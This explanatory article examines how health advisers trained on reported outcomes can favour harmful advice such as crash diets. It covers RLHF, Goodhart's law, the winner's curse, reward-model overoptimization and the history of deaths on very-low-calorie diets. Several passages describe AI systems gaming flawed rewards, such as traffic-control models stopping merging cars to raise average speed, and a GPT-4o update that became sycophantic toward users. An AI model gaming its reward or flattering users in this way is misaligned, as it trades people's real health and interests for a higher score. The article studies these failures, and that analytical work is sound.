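# Why outcome-optimized health recommendations can reward harmful short-term success

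## What is outcome-optimized health advice?

Outcome-optimized health advice comes from a system that changes what it recommends according to how earlier recommendations turned out. The system may be a diet app, an automated coaching program or a general chatbot. It can revise its recommendations every day, using measurements of its own users. Medical guidelines change more slowly, because a committee reads the trials, agrees on a recommendation and revisits it some years later.

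An outcome signal is any measurement taken after advice is given and used to judge that advice, such as a thumbs-up on a screen or a death record. A clinical outcome is, more narrowly, how a patient feels, functions or survives over the period that matters. Most signals that software can collect quickly are not clinical outcomes.

### One piece of diet advice in the loop

Suppose a man who weighs 95 kg asks a chatbot how to slim down before a wedding in six weeks. The chatbot could suggest a modest cut in calories and more walking, but it suggests a crash diet, which severely restricts calories for fast weight loss. He eats very little for three weeks, then writes back that he has lost 6 kg and is delighted. The operator's software scores his message, say 1 for success and 0 for failure, and adjusts the chatbot to suggest crash diets slightly more often to people with similar questions.

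The reward is the number the system is trained to increase. The man's message is a self-report, a person's own account of what they did, how they feel or what they achieved, and nobody weighed him. His weight loss is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, which here is his health. The operator set the horizon, the length of time after the advice over which results count, at three weeks. If the man regains the weight by the following spring, the regain falls outside the horizon and does not change the system.

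Researchers have built milder versions of this loop. In *Smartphone App Using Reinforcement Learning for Obesity*, Kurisu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) gave an app to 20 patients with obesity at the University of Tokyo Hospital for four weeks. Each evening, patients chose behaviors for the next day, such as eating fewer snacks, and a day later they recorded which ones they had done. The researchers drew the list from a therapy manual and the Japanese obesity guidelines, and patients could add their own behaviors. An algorithm decided which items appeared at the top.

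The app used Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown success rates. For each item, it counted how many times the patient had picked it (*N*) and how many times the patient had then done it (*a*). These counts give a probability distribution for the item's true completion rate θ, proportional to θ^*a*(1 − θ)^(*N* − *a*). The app drew one random value from each item's distribution and sorted the list by those values. An item that the patient did after 9 of 10 picks draws 10/12 on average, or about 0.83, while one done after 3 of 10 picks averages 4/12, or about 0.33. An item that the patient has never picked is equally likely to draw any value between 0 and 1, so it sometimes lands at the top and gets a trial.

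This app's ranking formula rewarded completion and ignored weight, although the researchers had daily readings from the Bluetooth scale patients stepped on every morning. An easy habit with no effect on weight would have outranked a hard one that reduced it. The lists narrowed, and eight of the 20 patients said in interviews that toward the end they mostly picked the same few items from the top and found it monotonous. The group's median body mass index fell from 34.9 to 34.1, but the algorithm may have had little to do with it, because there was no control group and eight patients were taking semaglutide or liraglutide, drugs that cause weight loss themselves.

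A chatbot writes free text rather than sorting a short list, and developers shape that text through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward and shifts toward whatever earned more. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text from a large body of writing, and they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model writes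 many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The people comparing answers may have no medical knowledge, and they choose before anyone has tried the advice.

ChatGPT's reward in training comes from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among them. OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets, and those weights shape the resulting model.

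### Four kinds of outcome signal

The signals that a health adviser could learn from differ most in how long they take to arrive.

| Outcome signal | Arrives after | Cost | Closeness to health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Seconds | Almost nothing | Reflects whether the user liked the answer |
| Self-reported result | Weeks | Low | Concerns a real change, as the user describes it |
| Laboratory marker | Hours to months | A test or a sensor for each user | Measures the body, but not how the person feels or how long they live |
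| Clinical outcome | Often years | High, since someone must follow many people | Is the thing that matters |

A thumbs-up on a diet plan usually comes before the first meal, so it can't reflect the diet's effects. A self-report after some weeks can, and its advantage over a proper measurement is mainly that it is cheaper. *An Adaptive Telephone Coaching Intervention*, a 2024 trial in an online weight-loss program, offered extra coaching to people who were losing too little early on and relied on self-reported weights at one month. The investigators listed this as a limitation, but noted that measured weights would have cost more and made the approach harder to use elsewhere. Participants also regained weight between months 4 and 12, which even an honest report at one month could not have shown.

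Laboratory markers don't depend on the user's opinion. *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, a pilot published in March 2026, used an algorithm to tailor advice about carbohydrates and walking, with the goal of improving blood glucose after meals. The glucose response improved by 23% on average in a short test. When a drug trial uses a marker like this in place of a clinical outcome, the marker is called a surrogate endpoint. Lower glucose after meals is a good sign for most people at risk of diabetes, but it doesn't show that they have avoided the disease.

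Sweetch, a commercial diabetes-prevention app that works without human coaches, shows how long health outcomes can take to appear. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) describes how the app sends a message, checks whether it led to action and adapts later messages to the response. The app can receive that signal within a day. The researchers' trial evaluated the app at 12 months on weight, physical activity and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. Type 2 diabetes takes longer to develop. Abusamaan and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of people with prediabetes develop it within ten years. A company that wanted to train on diagnoses would have to wait much of a decade, and would have replaced the app several times by then.

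App use, which can be measured quickly, may still track a slower outcome such as weight loss. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) counted the days on which 151 participants in the trial opened the Sweetch app. The third who opened it most often had about 3.3 times the odds of losing at least 5% of their weight, compared with the third who opened it least often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 9.42). Staff weighed the participants, so the result doesn't rely on self-reported weight. But the interval is wide, and people who are losing weight may open the app more because they enjoy seeing their progress. A system trained on app openings would assume that using the app causes the weight loss.

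### Why outcome data are attractive

Expert reviewers can miss errors in health advice that only patient outcomes reveal. OpenAI relies heavily on physicians to grade ChatGPT's answers to health questions, and by June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In one comparison, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians rated their answers below those from GPT‑5.5 Instant, the model free users had at the time. This is good evidence that the model writes answers physicians consider good. If physicians share a mistaken belief, though, the panel will mark the mistaken answer as correct.

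Outcome data can also test assumptions about how to deliver care. Diabetes-prevention programs traditionally depend on human coaches, and there were doubts about whether people would stick with a fully automated program. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to the Sweetch app or a coached program. The app proved noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a 2026 review, reports that 26.9% of each group lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. It also reports that 16.9% of the app group and 20.0% of the coached group lost at least 5% of their body weight, though the uncertainty around that difference allows for a coaching advantage of nearly ten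 percentage points. The trial weakens the case for requiring human coaches, but it does not rule out that they add some benefit.

People also respond differently to the same treatment. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Delivery of Weight Loss Treatment*, the summary of a US research grant, notes that a substantial minority of people in intensive weight-loss programs get no benefit, while some people in light programs lose a clinically meaningful amount. A guideline has to make one recommendation for a group, but a system that tracks each person's results can change a recommendation that isn't working for that person. Kurisu and colleagues took personalization further by training a separate model for each patient on that patient's data alone.

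Trials also exclude some people, as Abusamaan and colleagues did with anyone who was pregnant, on dialysis, recently treated for cancer or diagnosed with an eating disorder. Those exclusions are sensible for a study that encourages weight loss and exercise. But people in these groups still have questions about what to eat, and they often have combinations of conditions that no trial will ever study. A service with enough users will have advised many people like them, and their results could, in principle, be the only direct evidence available.

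### Health in ChatGPT and what companies train on

ChatGPT is the largest service with published figures. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space for health conversations, open at first to a small group of early users. People could connect medical records, Apple Health data and apps such as MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers, and the listed uses included advice on diet and exercise. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. On July 23, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number above 300 million and reported that the connected features were open to adults in the United States. Both figures include people who ask health questions without connecting their records.

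OpenAI changed its rule on training between the two launches. In January, it excluded every conversation in the health space from the training of its foundation models. But more than 70% of the early users' health conversations took place outside that space, and in July the company let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. OpenAI now excludes connected records, Apple Health information and conversations that use either from foundation model training, whatever the user's training setting. That setting still applies to health conversations that use none of this data. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, revised since September, gives the same rule. The wording in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated June 29, is a little less strict. It says that the exclusion applies "by default" and that a limited number of staff and contractors may access the data to improve model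 safety unless the user has opted out.

The man with the wedding has not connected any records, so the ordinary data setting applies to his conversation. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, this setting allows training unless the user turns it off. Even if he has turned it off, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI has not made clear what happens when someone rates an answer that drew on connected records, since one of its rules excludes such conversations from training but another allows training on rated conversations.

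Immediate user ratings are the outcome signal OpenAI is known to have trained a chatbot on. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the usual ways the company trains its models. An update that month added a new reward based on this feedback, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI also tests a candidate model on a small number of users before release and looks at their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. A model can therefore reach the public partly because users liked it, even if its reward never included ratings.

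Sweetch, a commercial health app, trains on whether users act on its messages. Physicians' grades are harder to classify, because OpenAI turns them into scoring guides for measuring its models and says it uses dedicated training for health, but doesn't specify the reward. Either way, the grades assess the text of an answer and don't record what happened to anyone who followed it.

As far as OpenAI's published accounts show, training a chatbot on users' later health results is only a possibility. Users mention their weight and blood tests in ordinary conversations, and those conversations may enter training, but the company has not described any system that uses such reports to score earlier advice. Connected health records would be a far better source because they contain dated weights, laboratory results and diagnoses for the same person over years, but OpenAI's policy keeps them out of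 training.

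## How can choosing advice by reported success favor harm?

Suppose an operator did score diet plans by the results that users report weeks later, and recommended the plan with the highest share of reported successes more often. Every calculation could be correct and every user honest, and the system could still come to favor a harmful plan. There are five separate causes:

- The harm comes after the horizon, so it never enters the score.
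- People who succeeded are likelier to report back than people who failed or came to harm, which is selective reporting.
- The top scorer among many plans owes part of its position to luck.
- Something raises the proxy while damaging health.
- A good average hides a minority whom the plan harms.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

When people start using a proxy to make choices, its link to the goal tends to weaken. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point, now known as Goodhart's law, about monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

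*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four failures that the law covers. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the score equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors that inflate the score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores leads to extreme cases where the score no longer tracks the benefit as it did before. Losing half a kilo a week may be good for an overweight man. A score that rises in proportion to weight lost would rate losing three kilos a week as six times better, although nobody had checked whether the benefit continues that far.

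In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the system and breaks the connection between measure and goal. For example, a teacher might raise students' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly invented story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, after which people bred cobras to collect the money. A diet app that gave a free month to everyone who reported success would probably get many more such reports.

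The five causes match these variants only roughly.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Later harm doesn't count | Extremal, if the plans with the biggest early results do worst later |
| Selective reporting | Failures are missing from the data | Regressional, if some plans' failures are quieter than others' |
| Many noisy options | The winner was partly lucky | Regressional |
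| A cause that raises the proxy and damages the goal | The score improves because health gets worse | Causal |
| Averages | Large gains for most people outweigh severe harm to a few | None of the four |

Averaging fits none of the variants because the score omits something important before anyone optimizes it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) has more suitable terms for such faults. Misweighting occurs when a proxy includes the right concerns in the wrong proportions, as when an average counts a serious injury as one more failed diet. A short horizon is a scope error, which means the proxy is measured over too narrow a stretch of time or space.

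### Two diet plans compared

Selective reporting has a simple formula. Let *s* be the share of people who truly succeed on a plan, *r*₁ the share of successes who report back, and *r*₀ the share of failures who report back. Of *N* people, *N* × *s* × *r*₁ report success and *N* × (1 − *s*) × *r*₀ report failure. The success rate among the reports is therefore

*s* × *r*₁ / (*s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀).

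If successes and failures report equally often, the reporting rates cancel and the formula gives *s*, the true rate.

In this invented example, an app recommends a gradual plan to 1,000 people and a severe plan to another 1,000. On both plans, 60% of the people who succeed and 10% of those who fail report back. At eight weeks, the actual success rate is 30% on the gradual plan and 70% on the severe plan. At two years, it is 20% on the gradual plan and 10% on the severe plan.

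| | Gradual plan | Severe plan |
|---|---|---|
| **At eight weeks** | | |
| True successes | 300 | 700 |
| Reports of success | 180 | 420 |
| Reports of failure | 70 | 30 |
| Success rate in the reports | 72% | 93% |
| **At two years** | | |
| True successes | 200 | 100 |
| Reports of success | 120 | 60 |
| Reports of failure | 80 | 90 |
| Success rate in the reports | 60% | 40% |

An operator who stops counting at eight weeks will promote the severe plan, because it really is ahead at that point. This mistake comes from the short horizon rather than selective reporting, and a two-year horizon reverses the ranking. But the success rates reported at two years are still too high, at three times the true rate for the gradual plan and four times for the severe plan. Someone who reads that 40% of people keep the weight off on a severe diet might reasonably try it, when the true figure is 10%.

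The two-year reports rank the plans correctly only because both plans have the same reporting rates. Selective reporting multiplies the true odds of success (successes divided by failures) by *r*₁/*r*₀, which is 6 in this example. Multiplying both plans' odds by the same number can't change which is higher. The true two-year odds are 200/800 for the gradual plan and 100/900 for the severe one, so the gradual plan's odds are 2.25 times as high. If the severe plan's multiplier were more than 2.25 times as large as the gradual plan's, the reports would put the wrong plan first again. That could happen if people who failed on the severe plan were too ill or too embarrassed to report back. If only 4% of them did so, instead of 10%, the app would receive 60 reports of success and 36 of failure. The severe plan's reported success rate would then be 62.5%, higher than the gradual plan's 60%.

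The app also records how many people never replied, which puts bounds on each plan's true success rate. At eight weeks, 750 people on the gradual plan haven't replied. If all of them failed, the plan's success rate is 18%, and if all of them succeeded, it is 93%. For the severe plan, the range is 42% to 97%. The ranges overlap, so the reports alone can't establish which plan worked better. Recruiting a million more users wouldn't narrow either range if they replied at the same rates. The operator needs some outside information about the people who don't reply.

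### The winner's curse

Even if everybody reports back and the follow-up is long enough, a plan's score depends partly on luck. The 50 people who try a plan may happen to be unusually determined. A system that picks the highest-scoring of many plans therefore tends to pick one that was lucky.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the size of this effect for a simple case. The score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Then

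expected true lead = measured lead × *V*(quality) / (*V*(quality) + *V*(noise)),

where the lead is the distance above the average plan and *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. If true quality and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so about half of a winner's apparent lead is real.

Suppose 16 plans have an average success rate of 50%. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and chance adds noise of the same size, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.77 standard deviations above the average, so the plan with the highest measured rate will typically show 75% success. Its true rate will be about 62.5%. With only four plans, the winner would show about 65% and have a true rate of about 57%. Choosing from more plans leads to a larger overestimate of the winner's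 success, but also to a better plan.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measures the quality of the choice separately, using regret, the amount lost by not choosing the truly best option. In its simulations, taking the top scorer was the recommended way to keep regret low whenever the options truly differed, even when the winner's score needed correction.

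The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are nearly equally good. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the top-scoring option's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overstatement falls to 0.07 and the chance of picking the best option rises to 98%.

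A system can make worse choices when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a rarely tried plan scores 20 points above average, but only a fifth of such a lead is real on average, so its expected true lead is 4 points. A well-tested plan scores 10 points above average, and four fifths of that lead is real on average, so its expected true lead is 8 points. Ranking by raw score picks the wrong plan. Unusual diets are often rarely tried, so a system that ignores sample size will recommend them too readily. The system can correct for this by shrinking each lead by the right fraction before ranking. *Embedded Agency* (2019) advises "just use Bayes" and considers regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat for this reason.

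Luck can also build up when a system revises itself many times. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, most proposed rewrites made performance worse. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on questions kept aside. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

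Hu and Tang also prove that a system can get steadily worse while every change it accepts looks like an improvement. Their proof assumes that all the proposed changes are equally harmful and that the system tests them on new questions each time. Suppose each change actually lowers performance by 5 points, and the noise in its measured effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. About 16% of such changes will appear to help and be accepted, with an average apparent gain of about 2.6 points. Whether this happens much in practice is less clear. Hu and Tang saw performance degrade in exploratory runs, but not in the runs they had registered in advance.

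### When a better score comes from worse health

Noise is as likely to favor a good plan as a bad one, but choosing by reported success favors harmful advice when whatever raises the score also harms the user. A man who barely drinks for a day will weigh less the next morning, but he has lost water rather than fat, and dehydration is dangerous. If users send happier reports after a chatbot tells them to cut back on fluids, training on those reports will make the advice more common. Manheim and Garrabrant call it metric manipulation when someone changes a measure by means other than progress toward the goal. Cutting back on fluids is worse, because it lowers weight while harming the health that the advice is meant to improve. The surrogate paradox is a version of this problem in drug trials, where a treatment improves a marker but makes patients worse off.

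Pan and colleagues produced a clear example using simulated traffic. They wanted a short average commute but rewarded a program controlling some of the cars for high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway. It also raised the average commute time because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

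The traffic case also shows how an average can hide harm to a minority. Most drivers had a faster trip, but a few were stuck. The same can happen in health without any clever strategy. Suppose one diet improves the health of 950 people by 5 points each on a 100-point scale and lowers the health of another 50 by 40 points each. Its average benefit is 2.75 points, so it beats a diet that gives everyone 2 points. Some people would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, but a system that ranks by averages would choose the first diet without anyone having considered the trade-off.

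Scoring each report as 1 or 0 loses even more information. In the two-plan example, 300 people on the severe plan have failed by eight weeks. If 20 of them end up in the hospital, each gets the same 0 as someone whose weight didn't change. A system that can identify which users will reward bad advice could do even more harm, because it could give that advice only to them.

### When is optimizing a proxy harmless?

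A proxy is safe to optimize if it ranks the options in the same order as the goal, even if it is wrong about everything else. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score that is always too high by the same amount. Selective reporting has a similar effect when reporting rates are equal across plans, because it inflates every plan's success rate but leaves the order intact. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the disagreement between two rewards as an angle, which is zero exactly when both rank all possible strategies identically.

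Real proxies don't meet that standard, so it matters how they go wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a score made of the goal plus an error, where both are normal but may be related. Call the variance of the goal *a*, the variance of the error *b* and their covariance *c*. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the average value of the goal is about

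*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If the errors are unrelated (*c* = 0) and the variances are equal, this is *m*/2, the same half as in the winner's curse. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive, so raising the threshold keeps improving the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, although the score becomes less and less useful for telling the top options apart.

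The fraction can become negative if errors are large and tend to favor bad options. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter-point drop in what one wants. Advice to restrict fluids would create this kind of relationship between weight loss and health.

The distribution of the errors also matters. Huge errors are too rare to matter much under a normal distribution, but under a power law, though still rare, they are common enough to dominate the top of a ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that normal errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, better scores at the very top go with worse results. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the share of options selected, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal.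 With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half of options. With 0.99, it is about the top 14%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion about language models trained on human feedback. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. Loosening this penalty still lets the model become more useful if the reward's errors have thin tails, but if the tails are thick, some models can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared to have thin-tailed errors, but they warn that other sources of reward may not.

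Theorems about unlimited errors don't strictly apply to success rates, which can't exceed 100%, but they still give reason to worry about the occasional plan whose score is very badly wrong. An example would be a diet that pleases nearly everyone for six weeks and makes them seriously ill a year later.

### Does stronger optimization always make matters worse?

Sometimes a proxy works well until a system searches hard enough to find the cases where it fails. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a question. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The system normally produces each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. At those frequencies, the reward's correlation with quality is about 0.88. But a system that always picks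 the highest reward will give the worst answer every time, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern on a larger scale. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the humans and define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and then optimized a language model's answers against these imperfect copies. One method was best-of-*n*: write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. As *n* grew, true quality first rose and then fell, following the formula

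true quality gained = *d* × (α − β*d*).

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly with the number of candidate answers, and going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a score stops tracking quality in cases unlike those it was learned from. The ordinary noise in their winner's curse formula can't explain the fall, because noise alone would only make true quality rise more slowly than the score. They give the example of answer length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and heavy optimization then produces answers far longer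 than any in that data. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the loss of quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as this harmful stage, where a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. Karwowski and colleagues looked for it in small simulated worlds such as grids and decision trees. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, then optimized each with increasing strength. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on how they built the proxies and isn't an estimate for real products, but it shows that optimizing a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to a decline.

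Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. With five of the nine, more capable programs got a better proxy score and a worse true result. Four of these five declines were sudden, so good results from a slightly weaker program would have given little warning. One of the five involved insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true goal was the patient's total cost. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, so the larger model would have been better for a patient who could easily afford it.

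*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies when picking the highest-scoring of many answers must eventually reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarizes the possible patterns: as the number of answers grows, true quality may keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover.

The result also depends on how the system searches. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-*n* on grade-school math problems and found that accuracy rose and then fell as *n* grew. When unfamiliar answers lost points, accuracy kept improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a gentler method on models that choose physical actions. Drawing at random from 75 candidates, with better odds for higher scores, worked only modestly better than always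 taking the top one.

The strength of a search matters mainly because of the options it can reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves an extreme case, in which a sufficiently capable system that maximizes an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy is astronomically detailed. It also shows that an imperfect proxy can still bring an improvement if the system's abilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

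The app that Kurisu and colleagues tested could only reorder a list of everyday behaviors, so at worst it was likely to favor easy habits that did nothing. A chatbot can write any diet plan, including ones no doctor has seen. If an operator trained both on the same reports of success, the chatbot would be far more likely to find a plan that earns excellent reports but harms the people who follow it.

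## Do crash diets work, and what do they cost?

Crash diets cause fast weight loss, and in randomized trials people who lost weight quickly didn't regain a larger share of it than people who lost it slowly. But some crash diets have killed people who were pleased with their progress. People on the fatal diets lost weight about as fast as people in modern supervised programs, so fast early loss is poor evidence that a diet is safe.

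### What happens in the first weeks

When people eat far less than they burn, their bodies soon use up much of their glycogen, the carbohydrate stored in the liver and muscles. An adult has roughly half a kilogram of glycogen, and each gram holds about three grams of water. Using all of it lowers body weight by about 2 kg but supplies only about 2,000 kcal, whereas a single kilogram of body fat supplies about 7,700 kcal.

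These figures can roughly account for the man who lost 6 kg in three weeks before a wedding. Suppose he ate 1,500 kcal a day less than he burned, a deficit of 10,500 kcal a week. In the first week, glycogen supplies 2,000 kcal of that and fat supplies the rest, so he loses about 1.1 kg of fat but 3.1 kg on the scale. In each of the next two weeks, he loses about 1.4 kg, all of it fat. In total he loses nearly 6 kg, of which just under 4 kg is fat. The other 2 kg will return within days once he eats normally. An app that recorded his weight after one week would show more than twice the loss of either later week.

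This calculation leaves out lean tissue, such as muscle, which the body also breaks down. Lean tissue contains much less energy per kilogram than fat, so losing it produces more weight loss for the same energy deficit. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to un-published ECO 2026 abstract* (2026), the nutrition researcher Adam Collins disputes the common belief that fast dieting causes more muscle loss than slow dieting. In his group's observations of people on very strict diets, the loss of lean tissue depended on how much weight they lost rather than how fast, apart from an early drop that was largely glycogen and water.

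Energy expenditure falls too, partly because a smaller body needs less energy. It also falls somewhat further than the lost tissue would predict, which researchers call metabolic adaptation. This extra drop is usually small. *Metabolic adaptation is associated with less weight and fat mass loss* estimates it at about 100 kcal a day during a diet, roughly the energy in a banana, and about 50 kcal a day once weight is stable. *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* describes a study in which it was undetectable after a year. *Metabolic adaptation is not a major barrier to weight-loss maintenance* (Martins, Gower and colleagues, 2020) bases its conclusion on measurements taken after weight loss and again one and two years later.

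Hunger tends to grow as well. As fat stores shrink, the body makes less leptin, a hormone that curbs appetite, and more ghrelin, which stimulates it. Someone who can put up with the extra hunger for three weeks before a wedding may find it unbearable over a year.

### Regain after "The Biggest Loser"

The strongest evidence for a lasting metabolic slowdown comes from "The Biggest Loser," an American television contest in which people with obesity competed to lose the most weight through dieting and intense exercise. The contestants lost about 30% of their weight in 30 weeks. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health measured 14 of them again six years later. They still burned about 500 kcal a day less at rest than expected for their size, and had regained an average of about two thirds of the lost weight, according to Patient Care Online's *Obesity expert discusses an unexpected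 metabolic response to weight loss*.

The contestants' results don't fit the idea that a slow metabolism caused the regain. The size of the slowdown at the end of the contest was unrelated to later regain, according to Harvard Health's *Exercise, metabolism, and weight*. After six years, the people who had kept off the most weight had the largest slowdown. In *Energy compensation and metabolic adaptation* (2021), Kevin Hall, one of the researchers, suggests that the contestants' bodies may have burned less energy at rest to compensate for a large, sustained increase in physical activity.

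The follow-up was small and had no comparison group, and few dieters exercise as much as the contestants did, so it can't establish what an ordinary crash diet does to metabolism. It does show that people can regain most of a large early weight loss. Whether the regain is itself harmful is a separate question.

### Deaths on liquid protein

In 1976, the book *The Last Chance Diet* popularized liquid protein, a flavored solution made from collagen or gelatin. Reports of deaths followed, and US health agencies investigated. Sours, Frattali and colleagues (1981), in *Sudden death associated with very low calorie weight reduction regimens*, reviewed 58 reports involving liquid protein and similar diets. They excluded cases with unreliable or incomplete histories and deaths that an existing disease might explain, which left 17 people, 16 of them women, with a median age of 35. All had lived on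 about 300 to 400 kcal a day for two to eight months, and their median weight loss was 39 kg. They died between July 1977 and the first week of January 1978.

Most of the patients had felt very well and been pleased with their weight loss, though hair loss and feeling cold were common complaints. None had symptoms of heart failure. Six had low potassium at least once during the diet, but standard laboratory tests found no persistent abnormality in any patient tested. Then their hearts developed dangerous rhythms. In the 11 patients whose abnormal rhythms were observed, doctors tried repeated electric shocks and standard drugs without lasting success. At autopsy the hearts looked normal to the naked eye, but under the microscope pathologists found wasted muscle, a change also seen in starvation.

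Stopping the diet didn't immediately remove the danger. Seven of the 17 died in the early stages of eating more again. One of them had begun eating more because of an abnormal heart tracing, and she died suddenly three weeks later.

Sours and colleagues had no control group, and all their reports came from volunteers. They still considered it highly probable that the diets caused the deaths, because the cases shared an unusual pattern and coincided with a fad. They also cite an experiment in which six people with obesity lived on 300 kcal of collagen a day in a hospital ward. Three developed abnormal heart rhythms, many of them potentially life-threatening. Monitors worn for 24 hours detected these, but the standard weekly heart tracings missed them.

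The risk to an individual dieter is uncertain. *Very low calorie diets are associated with transient ventricular impairment* reports 46 deaths among 800,000 users, which differs from both the 58 reports and the 17 unexplained deaths that Sours and colleagues counted. Voluntary reporting probably missed some deaths, and some reported deaths may have been unrelated to the diet. Taken at face value, 46 deaths in 800,000 is about one in 17,000. If an app had scored every death as a failure, the diet's success rate would have fallen by only about 0.006 percentage points. An app that relied on self-reports would have missed these deaths entirely.

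Investigators noticed the problem because the deaths were unusual. Physicians don't expect a 35-year-old with healthy coronary arteries to die suddenly of an uncontrollable heart rhythm. A few dozen extra deaths would have been hard to see in the total, since hundreds of the 800,000 adults would have died of other causes over those several months.

### Gallstones in a Swedish weight-loss program

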